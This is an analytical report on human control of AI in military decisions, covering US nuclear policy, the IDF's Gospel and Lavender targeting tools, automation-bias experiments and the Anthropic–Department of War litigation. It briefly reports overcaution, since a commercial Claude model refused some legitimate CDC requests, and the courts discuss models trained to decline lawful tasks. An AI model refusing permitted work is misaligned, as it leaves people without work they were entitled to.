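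The US defence act for fiscal 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from the leadership and the principle that carrying out a President's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The act sets no penalty for violating this policy, which protects the steps after the President's decision better than the steps before it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of June 2026 is stricter. Liang reports that it would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". To become law, it would have to survive negotiations with the House over the defence bill. It would rule out an American version of Perimeter's automatic mode, but probably not the version with officers in a bunker, because the officers would make the final decision.

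The committee left out a ban on using AI at the earlier stage of choosing targets for nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had proposed that ban in a separate bill on 2 June. Even together, the two bans would not clearly cover software used to warn the President of an attack.

The Biden administration came closer in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's nuclear decision. But a later administration can drop that policy, and "in the loop" is a low standard for a warning display, one that the duty officers of June 1980 would have met.

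Getto wants AI out of nuclear command and control entirely. That would protect the decision most, but it would also rule out software that might have spotted the faulty chip. A narrower rule could let AI flag problems but give the people who assess an attack guaranteed access to sensor data that no AI has filtered, and the right to report that they don't believe the display. This would need no new technology, since Petrov had both in 1983.

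## Israel after 7 October 2023: strike authority moved down the ranks

On 7 October 2023, a few hours into a Hamas-led attack that killed about 1,200 people, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) delegated authority over conventional strikes in Gaza to lower-ranking officers. They started using it at once, whereas Eisenhower's commanders never used the nuclear authority he gave them in advance. Within days, the officers were also using AI tools to find more targets. They could still refuse any target, but several have said they spent very little time deciding whether to.

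### The order of 7 October

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, senior commanders gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike thousands of locations in Gaza, according to Ynet's summary of a December 2024 New York Times investigation. The summary doesn't give the officers' exact ranks. The targets included low-ranking militants whom the army had not pursued in earlier rounds of fighting, and officers could endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that forces could now attack an ordinary militant at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when he was alone outside.

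| Date | Who could approve a strike | Civilians it could endanger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 7 October 2023 | Typically senior command | Usually none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers as well | Up to 20 |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | No reported change | Up to 500 a day across all strikes |
| Two days later | No reported change | No daily limit |
| From November 2023 | No reported change | Half the earlier number for low-level targets |

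Senior officers also approved some strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew could each endanger more than 100 civilians. Delegation therefore helps explain the large number of strikes on minor targets, but the most dangerous individual strikes still went to senior officers for approval.

An unnamed senior officer told the newspaper that the army believed Israel's existence was at stake. Gunmen were still inside the country, Hezbollah might invade from Lebanon, and senior command could not approve thousands of strikes quickly enough. This was a good reason to delegate strike authority, but a weaker one for raising the limit for a low-ranking militant at home, who was less of a danger that afternoon than the gunmen in Israeli towns.

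IDF sources described the daily limit of 500 as a precaution to hold down the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, thought mid-level officers might have read it as a quota. The limit of 20 carries the same risk. An officer who sees an estimate of 18 may conclude that the strike is allowed without asking, as the law requires, whether killing this particular militant is worth endangering 18 people.

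The estimates were also often rough. Officers had previously watched individual buildings, but they now relied heavily on a statistical model that used mobile phone activity across a wide area. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, which made it hard for people to charge their phones. The count could therefore have missed families whose phones were dead.

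The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, shows how the precautions changed. In 2014 the IDF phoned his neighbours and gave a further warning before it bombed his house. Everyone got out, including him. On 10 October 2023 the IDF gave no warning before it bombed a house he was visiting, killing him and 20 members of his extended family. The army was no longer willing to let a target escape in order to spare civilians. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* quotes the newspaper's use of Airwars data, which record 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people.

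The evidence for the order itself is strong. The reporters reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed more than 100 people, including over 25 who had helped select or approve targets. The IDF confirmed that its rules changed after 7 October but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

### What the Gospel and Lavender do

Officers struck so fast that they used up the army's prepared list of targets within days. The IDF turned to AI to refill it. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) helps identify fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender helps identify people, according to IEMed (2025). Both are decision-support systems, so neither can fire a weapon.

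A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, describes the Gospel as a layer on top of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One checks years of satellite photographs for small changes in a field that might indicate a buried rocket launcher. A former military leader said this cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch has studied a 2023 presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and believes that the tool he described is either Lavender or closely related to it. That tool starts with people the army already suspects, identifies what their data have in common and looks for the same patterns in everyone else's data. Being in a chat group with a known militant may raise a person's score, as may changing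 phones or addresses often. A militant might change phones to avoid surveillance, but families who have been repeatedly displaced will also have changed address often.

Officers choose the score above which the army may treat someone as a target. A lower threshold produces more names and probably a larger share of mistakes. Whoever sets it is therefore making a command decision that affects thousands of people, before anyone reviews a particular name.

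The most serious claims about Lavender come from six unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. Fortune (2024) summarised Abraham's report. The table compares these and other claims with the IDF's published account.

| Claim | Source | The IDF's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza; the Gospel produced 100 a day | Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, by name, in the NZ Herald | The Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to research |
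| Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza and at one point listed up to 37,000 people | Unnamed intelligence officers, in Fortune | It is a database, and not a list of people whom forces may attack |
| About 10 percent of its identifications were wrong | Unnamed intelligence officers, in +972 Magazine | Staff regularly update the database and verify its data |
| Officers took about 20 seconds to sign off a strike, and many checked only that the target was a man | Unnamed intelligence officers, in +972 Magazine | An analyst must examine each case independently |
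| Vetting took from three minutes to five hours | Investigation with mostly unnamed sources, in the NZ Herald | No time given |
| The army cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one | Two unnamed people, in the NZ Herald | Being in the database is never enough by itself |

If the 10 percent error rate held across a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught women listed by mistake but very few of the other errors. Fortune reports that the training data included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat such workers as militants, and the men among them would have passed the check.

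### The IDF's denial

The IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that the two tools select targets autonomously or that forces use them to break international law. According to its account, which it updated in October 2026, an analyst decides whether a suggested object or person is a lawful target, an authorised intelligence officer approves that finding, and an operational commander then decides whether to attack. The commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike.

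This mostly answers a different charge. The unnamed officers describe people who approved the software's suggestions almost without looking, not software that attacks by itself. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes one who told Abraham that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Twenty seconds is too short for the independent examination that the IDF requires. Either these officers broke the procedure, or their commanders let it lapse, or the testimony is wrong.

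The IDF went further in its response to the Guardian, a British newspaper that also reported the testimony. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which a serving officer described machine learning "for finding new terrorists". The denial might be true in a narrow sense if the army regards the score as a research aid and uses "identify" only for what the analyst does.

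RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully check the claims unless the IDF opens its systems, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where forces used the tools. The general function of both tools is well supported, partly by the IDF's own descriptions, but the 20-second and 10 percent figures come from anonymous sources. Those figures may well be accurate for some officers during the first weeks, but there is no good basis for applying them to the whole war.

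### How the time per target shrinks

An approver's time for each target depends on simple arithmetic:

*minutes per proposal = number of approvers × minutes each has for approvals ÷ number of proposals.*

In a hypothetical army, four generals share the authority to approve strikes. When a crisis begins, the army lets 40 lieutenant colonels approve them instead. A few days later, it starts using software that proposes targets.

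| | Before the crisis | After delegation | After the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approvers | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Minutes each has per day | 120 | 240 | 240 |
| Proposals per day | 8 | 160 | 1,200 |
| Minutes per proposal | 60 | 60 | 8 |

Delegation here lets the army handle 20 times as many proposals without reducing the hour spent on each. The time per target falls because the software adds proposals and the army does not add approvers to match.

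Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes. The lieutenant colonels have 9,600 minutes a day between them, so they can check 320 of the 1,200 proposals. If they approve the other 880 unread and one in ten is wrong, they approve about 88 wrong targets a day. Each officer still has the same legal right to refuse, and may be held responsible for the resulting strikes under the doctrine of command responsibility. The army could keep the 30-minute check by using 150 approvers or by leaving 880 proposals in the queue overnight.

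Israel's actual staffing may not have been this tight. The NZ Herald article reports that the IDF's target centre had about 300 soldiers, working around the clock, and cites an IDF announcement that the Gospel had helped to hit 12,000 targets by 2 November 2023, or roughly 440 a day. If each soldier worked eight hours a day, the centre had more than five hours of labour for each target struck. The true figure was lower, because many of the soldiers had other jobs and they must also have spent time on proposals they rejected. Still, a staff shortage doesn't seem enough to explain a 20-second review.

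Pressure from above and the mood of the army probably mattered as much. Five senior officers told the New York Times that the prevailing attitude was "harbu darbu", slang for attacking without restraint. An officer who used Lavender said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. Grief may indeed make a soldier a poor judge of who is a militant, but it would then also weaken the check on Lavender, since soldiers were supposed to catch its mistakes.

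More senior commanders had another reason not to refuse. According to the investigation in the NZ Herald, their reports did not indicate whether a target came from an algorithm or a human source, so a general who wanted to be more careful with the software's suggestions could not identify them.

### Whether people overrule machine advice

Even an officer with enough time may defer to the software. Bode, a professor of international relations, warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) that a human in the loop can be "ornamental". Bode cites research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which gets stronger under stress.

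Experiments with military tasks support part of this warning. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had more than 500 people act as armed drone operators. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, and had to identify it and decide whether to fire. Before they settled on an answer, a robot gave them random advice. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed themselves in most cases. Their accuracy fell from around 70 percent to around 50 percent, no better than chance.

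That result is alarming, but the participants had little except a fading memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. An analyst with a file of intercepts and photographs has better grounds for disagreeing, if there is time to read it. The participants were also students and members of the public, and soldiers might behave differently.

The earlier *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, suggests that people's experience with AI affects how readily they defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person gave a first answer, some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and all could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer too much, and this tendency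 levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course that makes officers comfortable with a targeting tool, without teaching them how it fails, might therefore make them worse at overruling it.

People can also distrust a machine too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed students photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

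These findings are compatible, because people seem to trust an unfamiliar machine until they see it fail, and then trust it too little. But The New York Times found that the IDF often failed to investigate its strikes in Gaza thoroughly, so an officer who had approved a bad target might never have learned of the mistake. Too little trust can also be deadly, as the crew of the Vincennes would have spared an airliner if they had believed their computers.

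An army could measure the problem by inserting known mistakes into the queue and counting how many its officers reject. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of guns to some scans. If officers approved nearly all the planted mistakes, their commander would know that their right to refuse was no longer catching mistakes, and could slow the queue before the next real one.

### Moving approval back up

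The IDF later moved strike authority back up the ranks. Ynet's *Gaza war exposes rifts within IDF over civilian casualties* reports that more than 18 months into the war, the head of the Israeli Air Force, Major General Tomer Bar, began personally approving every Air Force strike. The army's Southern Command chose the targets and issued the orders, while the Air Force decided how to carry them out and could refuse. Pilots had been finding that strikes killed more civilians than estimated, and unnamed Air Force officials said they got poor cooperation when they tried to find out why.

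Bar's review gave a second service a veto at the highest level, a stronger check than another signature within Southern Command. But he would have relied on much of the same intelligence, and the Air Force's complaint was partly about that intelligence.

In August 2026 the IDF went further and required the chief of staff, Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, to approve all strikes in Gaza. Until then, a division commander's approval had been enough, according to security sources cited by Army Radio and reported in The Jerusalem Post. Troops under immediate threat can still fire without seeking approval, Israel National News reports.

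Officers quoted anonymously in Ynet's *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'* said there had been no strikes for several days, although targeted killings had recently taken place every day. "When you do not have to ask too high up, you act," one of them said. The first strike under the new rule killed the commander of a Hamas cell on 12 August, according to Ynet's *New Gaza restrictions*.

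The higher approval level was only one cause. Army Radio also pointed to a general decline in the number of targets, and Ynet's military sources said that political directives tied to negotiations had temporarily halted targeted killings. But requiring higher approval also limits the number of strikes. A chief of staff who has two hours a day for approvals and spends 30 minutes on each can approve at most four strikes, however many the software proposes. That protects civilians from hasty decisions, but a militant whom the army could lawfully attack may be gone by the time the answer comes, and some of the officers expected Hamas to use the quiet to rebuild.

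### AI and targets in the 2026 war with Iran

Israel has since used AI on a larger scale against Iran, in the 2026 campaign it calls Operation Roaring Lion. Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's Matzpen software unit, told Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* that headquarters, pilots and soldiers at the front now share one system and the same data. That should help a commander send a cancellation quickly. But sharing data also makes a colleague's second opinion a weaker check, as with the Patriot crews of 2003.

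Much less is public about the American side of the campaign. The head of Central Command could delegate approvals to subordinates, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published which ranks could approve a target suggested by software, how many such targets there were, or how long anyone spent on each. Its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's Claude models doesn't answer those questions. An official assurance that a human approved every strike would not answer them either, since the same could be said of the officer who spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza.

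## Anthropic and the Department of War: may a supplier limit a military AI?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the Department of War use them for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Unlike those who could refuse a target in Gaza, who all served in the IDF, Anthropic is outside the armed forces. The department responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since reviewed that decision under different laws and reached opposite results.

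A supplier can limit what a commander does with a military AI in three ways:

- **Contract terms.** The customer promises not to use the system for certain purposes.
- **Remote access.** The supplier's staff can change or switch off a system that is already in use.
- **Training.** The supplier builds a model that declines certain tasks, or adds such limits to the next version.

### How the talks broke down

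American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public and could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the two exclusions applied throughout.

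In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform that the department runs. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" terms, which left the department's negotiators little room to accept the exclusions.

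| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gives him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bars military contractors from doing any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws |
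| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | Lin suspends the bans and one of the designations |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the department, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

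At the February meeting Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also made two threats that are hard to reconcile: to declare the company a supply chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat its products as essential and force it to supply them without restrictions. Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, and gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out. Units that depend on Claude need time to replace it, but six more months of use makes little sense if the supplier might sabotage it.

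Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exclusions. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued mainly that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Better software could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but would probably strengthen the objection to surveillance.

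### What a contract term can stop

A contract term can forbid a use in advance, but it works only if the customer keeps its promise. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not see how the department used Claude. If an officer had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, the contract would have given Anthropic no way to stop an attack. Anthropic might have learned of it from a newspaper weeks later, and could then have sued or declined to renew the contract.

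Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department of War, wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he was referring to a meeting in December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its exclusions. Lin described this as an offer to relax a ban, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any further say over operations.

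The department was right that such an offer is of little use in a fast attack. A missile battery's crew may have only 30 seconds to call its own headquarters, let alone Anthropic. But without the offer, the ban would have had no exceptions, so the phone call gave Anthropic no power that the contract hadn't already given it.

The department's other complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, adds that press reports in the case file identified the contractor as Palantir and the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

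Lin gave the episode little weight because the file didn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the legality of the mission, Anthropic took no action to stop the mission, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. The appeals court took the episode more seriously because it had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. A supplier's question doesn't stop an operation by itself, but a commander who hears of one the night before a raid has to consider whether the software will work.

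### Remote access to a deployed model

In his memorandum of 2 March, the main document behind the designations, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". A company with that power could abort a mission without being in the chain of command.

Lin found that Anthropic had no such power. Once the company hands a model over to the department or one of its contractors, its staff can't change it, shut it down or read what users type. A monitoring tool on the government version gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't intervene. To update the model, the company has to train a replacement rather than send out a small overnight update, and the department and its cloud providers test the replacement before anyone installs it.

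The department offered no evidence to the contrary, and its position changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risks of new versions. The department's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made the same point to the appeals court in May. Courthouse News quotes him as saying it was factually incorrect to suggest that the company could "pull the plug" as American jets were about to strike in Iran.

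Lin's findings are strong evidence about Claude on the department's systems, but they don't cover every AI product. If a model runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can usually stop a customer from using it by closing the customer's account.

### What the next version will refuse

The appeals court relied on the third kind of power, training. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude to block actions the company wants to prevent. Anthropic has disabled some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written constitution, whose principles include weighing helpfulness against harm.

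Katsas noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the best-documented example, a mild one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. According to Lin's order, Anthropic worked promptly to fix this, and nothing suggested that the agency thought the refusals were malicious.

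The department can decline a new version, but it must eventually install a model whose training it didn't supervise. Katsas wrote that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Lin answered a similar argument by pointing out that the department tests each version with realistic requests and decides when to install it. The department had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

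Testing gives less assurance when refusals are rare. If a new version declines one targeting request in ten, a test of 50 typical requests has a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one refusal. If it declines one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests would miss the problem about nine times out of ten. Requests in a crisis may also be unlike anything the testers tried, as the Tornado was for Patriot's software.

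The same arithmetic applies to every company's models and to accidental refusals, so it is a better argument for keeping a backup than for excluding one supplier. Unlike its competitors, Anthropic did tell the department that it considered some lawful uses off limits, and a buyer could reasonably wonder whether the next version's training would reflect that view. But a company with the same view could have kept quiet, leaving the department with less warning.

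### Two laws, two results

Judge Lin reviewed the designation under section 3252 of title 10, and the D.C. Circuit reviewed the one under section 4713 of title 41. Both laws let the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive technology. Congress passed section 4713 in 2018 and gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review designations made under it.

| | Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 |
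| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does an open contract dispute count? | No, the law is aimed at covert acts | The limits that Anthropic builds into Claude count, whatever its motive |
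| Were milder measures available? | The department never seriously considered them | The Secretary could reasonably choose a clean break |
| Was the notice fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, because Anthropic could respond soon afterwards |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the laws are worded. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the definition in section 4713 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The same conduct can therefore make a supplier a supply chain risk under one law but not the other.

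Lin's criticism of the procedure is persuasive. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The assessment came one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation, and it didn't discuss any milder measure. The department could, for example, have stopped buying Claude and written the same condition into its contracts with other suppliers.

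The D.C. Circuit reasoned that a narrower order would have required examining every possible use of Claude by each major contractor, which would have been slow and costly. That is a fair reason for a broad exclusion from military systems. The majority also held that any mistake about notice was harmless, because the department sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it on 3 June.

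### The dispute over motive

The two courts considered the same few weeks and reached opposite conclusions about why the department acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still given it a large contract. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, but the department kept negotiating and acted only after he refused its terms.

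Lin relied more on the language and the timing. Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No one had called the two exclusions a security risk in the two years they had been in force. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

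That email fits the majority's account fairly well, since a contract dispute would end when the two sides agreed on a contract. But the department later told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If the department really believed that in March, a signed contract would not have reassured it. Its later conduct also suggests that its fear was limited. According to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, by April.

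The courts were also judging different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, which Anthropic's refusal could plausibly explain. Lin also reviewed Trump's ban, which covered every federal agency, and Hegseth's order to contractors. Taken literally, that order would have stopped a company that sells paint to the Navy from using Claude for its payroll. The department's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed the order. Refusing one contract term doesn't explain measures that broad, so Lin's finding of retaliation is more convincing for those measures.

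Her ruling blocked both orders, but the section 4713 exclusion remains in force. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the D.C. Circuit panel, thought that section 4713 didn't authorise the exclusion, so she did not address the free speech claim. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She argued that it therefore covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing limits the government dislikes.

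The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the earlier law had "an adversary", and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But the majority's reading is very broad. It would also cover a company that programs its drones not to fly over airports, since that company manipulates a product to deny some of its functions. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but judges tend to defer to such findings, especially in wartime. When the same three judges refused to suspend the designation in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchases during an active conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes that passage.

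Henderson also warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Other suppliers share the worry. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and creating uncertainty for contractors.

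On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by late November.

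### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

Trump's June memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, addresses the fear that a supplier could switch off a military system remotely. It requires that no commercial entity be able to disable or alter a military or intelligence AI system without the government's approval.

The clause concerns what a company is able to do, so it plainly forbids an unapproved remote switch, which Anthropic had shown it didn't have. It doesn't by itself forbid a contract term, because a customer's promise doesn't give the supplier a way to disable anything. The "any lawful use" order deals with contract terms.

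Training is the difficult case because a new version with new refusals alters the system, but the department approves each version before installing it. If testers miss a refusal, the company could say that the government approved it along with the rest of the model, and the department could reply that it never approved a refusal it didn't know about.

The clause has a good security rationale, because an enemy who broke into a company's network might be able to use the company's remote switch. It also keeps the decision with officials who have a legal right to make it. But engineers are often the first to discover a fault. If a company learned at 2 a.m. that its software had begun to label ambulances as rocket launchers, its staff would have to find an official who could approve a shutdown, and people might die while they looked. The department could reduce that risk by keeping an officer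 on duty who can give approval within minutes.

### What other companies accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's ban. OpenAI's published terms allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said that the models would run in the cloud under its own safeguards, and that the rules in force at signing would still apply even if the government later loosened them. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier.

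OpenAI's exclusion is probably much narrower than Anthropic's, though the two sound similar. It applies only where the rules already require human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. The exclusion might therefore not cover a weapon that had passed the directive's senior review. Anthropic's term would have ruled out lethal autonomous warfare even where it was lawful.

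In a memorandum to his staff that the press obtained, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not neutral, since his company had just lost the department's business to a competitor. But the safeguards do raise a question under NSPM-11, because a company that runs the model in its own cloud and maintains the filters around it may well be able to alter what the model does. That gives OpenAI more technical power over a deployed system than Anthropic had, unless the contract requires the department to approve each change.

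### Starlink over Ukraine in 2022

The war in Ukraine gives some basis for the fear that a supplier might withhold its service during a battle. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian forces came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX. Drone crews used it to send back video, and commanders used it to talk to their units. SpaceX controlled where the terminals worked. Two episodes from the autumn of 2022 are often confused with each other.

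Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk described a Ukrainian drone-boat attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Isaacson originally wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the coast, and that the boats lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to enable it because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account to say that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had declined to extend it.

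The common claim that Musk switched off Starlink during the Sevastopol attack is wrong, according to its author's own correction. Musk has said that American sanctions kept SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn the service on. If so, the President could have overruled him, but the Ukrainian commander of the attacking boats could not.

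The other episode, if it happened as reported, was a real shutdown. In July 2025 a Reuters investigation reported that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage in late September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory in the south. At least a hundred terminals reportedly went dark in areas that included part of the Kherson region. Troops lost contact, drones stopped sending video, and an attempt to surround Russian forces at Beryslav stalled. Reuters based its account of the order on three unnamed people. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate without saying which parts, and Musk had earlier said that he would never do such a thing. Ukrainian soldiers did complain of outages at the time, but the outages alone don't show that Musk ordered them.

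Even the undisputed part shows that Musk, unlike Anthropic, could decide during an operation whether a weapon had a working link. The crews who depended on that link had no time to find another supplier. The Pentagon's main remedy was to become the customer, and in June 2023 it confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX to provide Starlink for Ukraine. That gave an elected government more say over the service, though SpaceX still owned the satellites.

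### Elected authority and the maker's judgement

The case for the department starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's directors. A destroyer may carry software from a dozen suppliers. If each excluded a different lawful use, the captain would need legal advice to know which uses were allowed, and the ship's real rules of engagement would depend partly on people nobody elected. The department also has to plan, and it can work around a weapon it knows it lacks more easily than one that might not be available.

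Joel Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit, makes a moderate version of this case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that supplies essential software while reserving control over lawful military uses of it. Anthropic conceded much of this when Amodei wrote in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

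The case for Anthropic begins with the company's knowledge of its product. A jet engine maker may refuse to sell an engine for use above a certain temperature without trying to command the air force. Amodei told the department in January that Anthropic based its limits on its understanding of how its models fail. A customer under pressure may not want to hear about those failures. Hawley's warning did not stop the US Army from using Patriot's automatic mode, but a refusal to sell is much harder to ignore.

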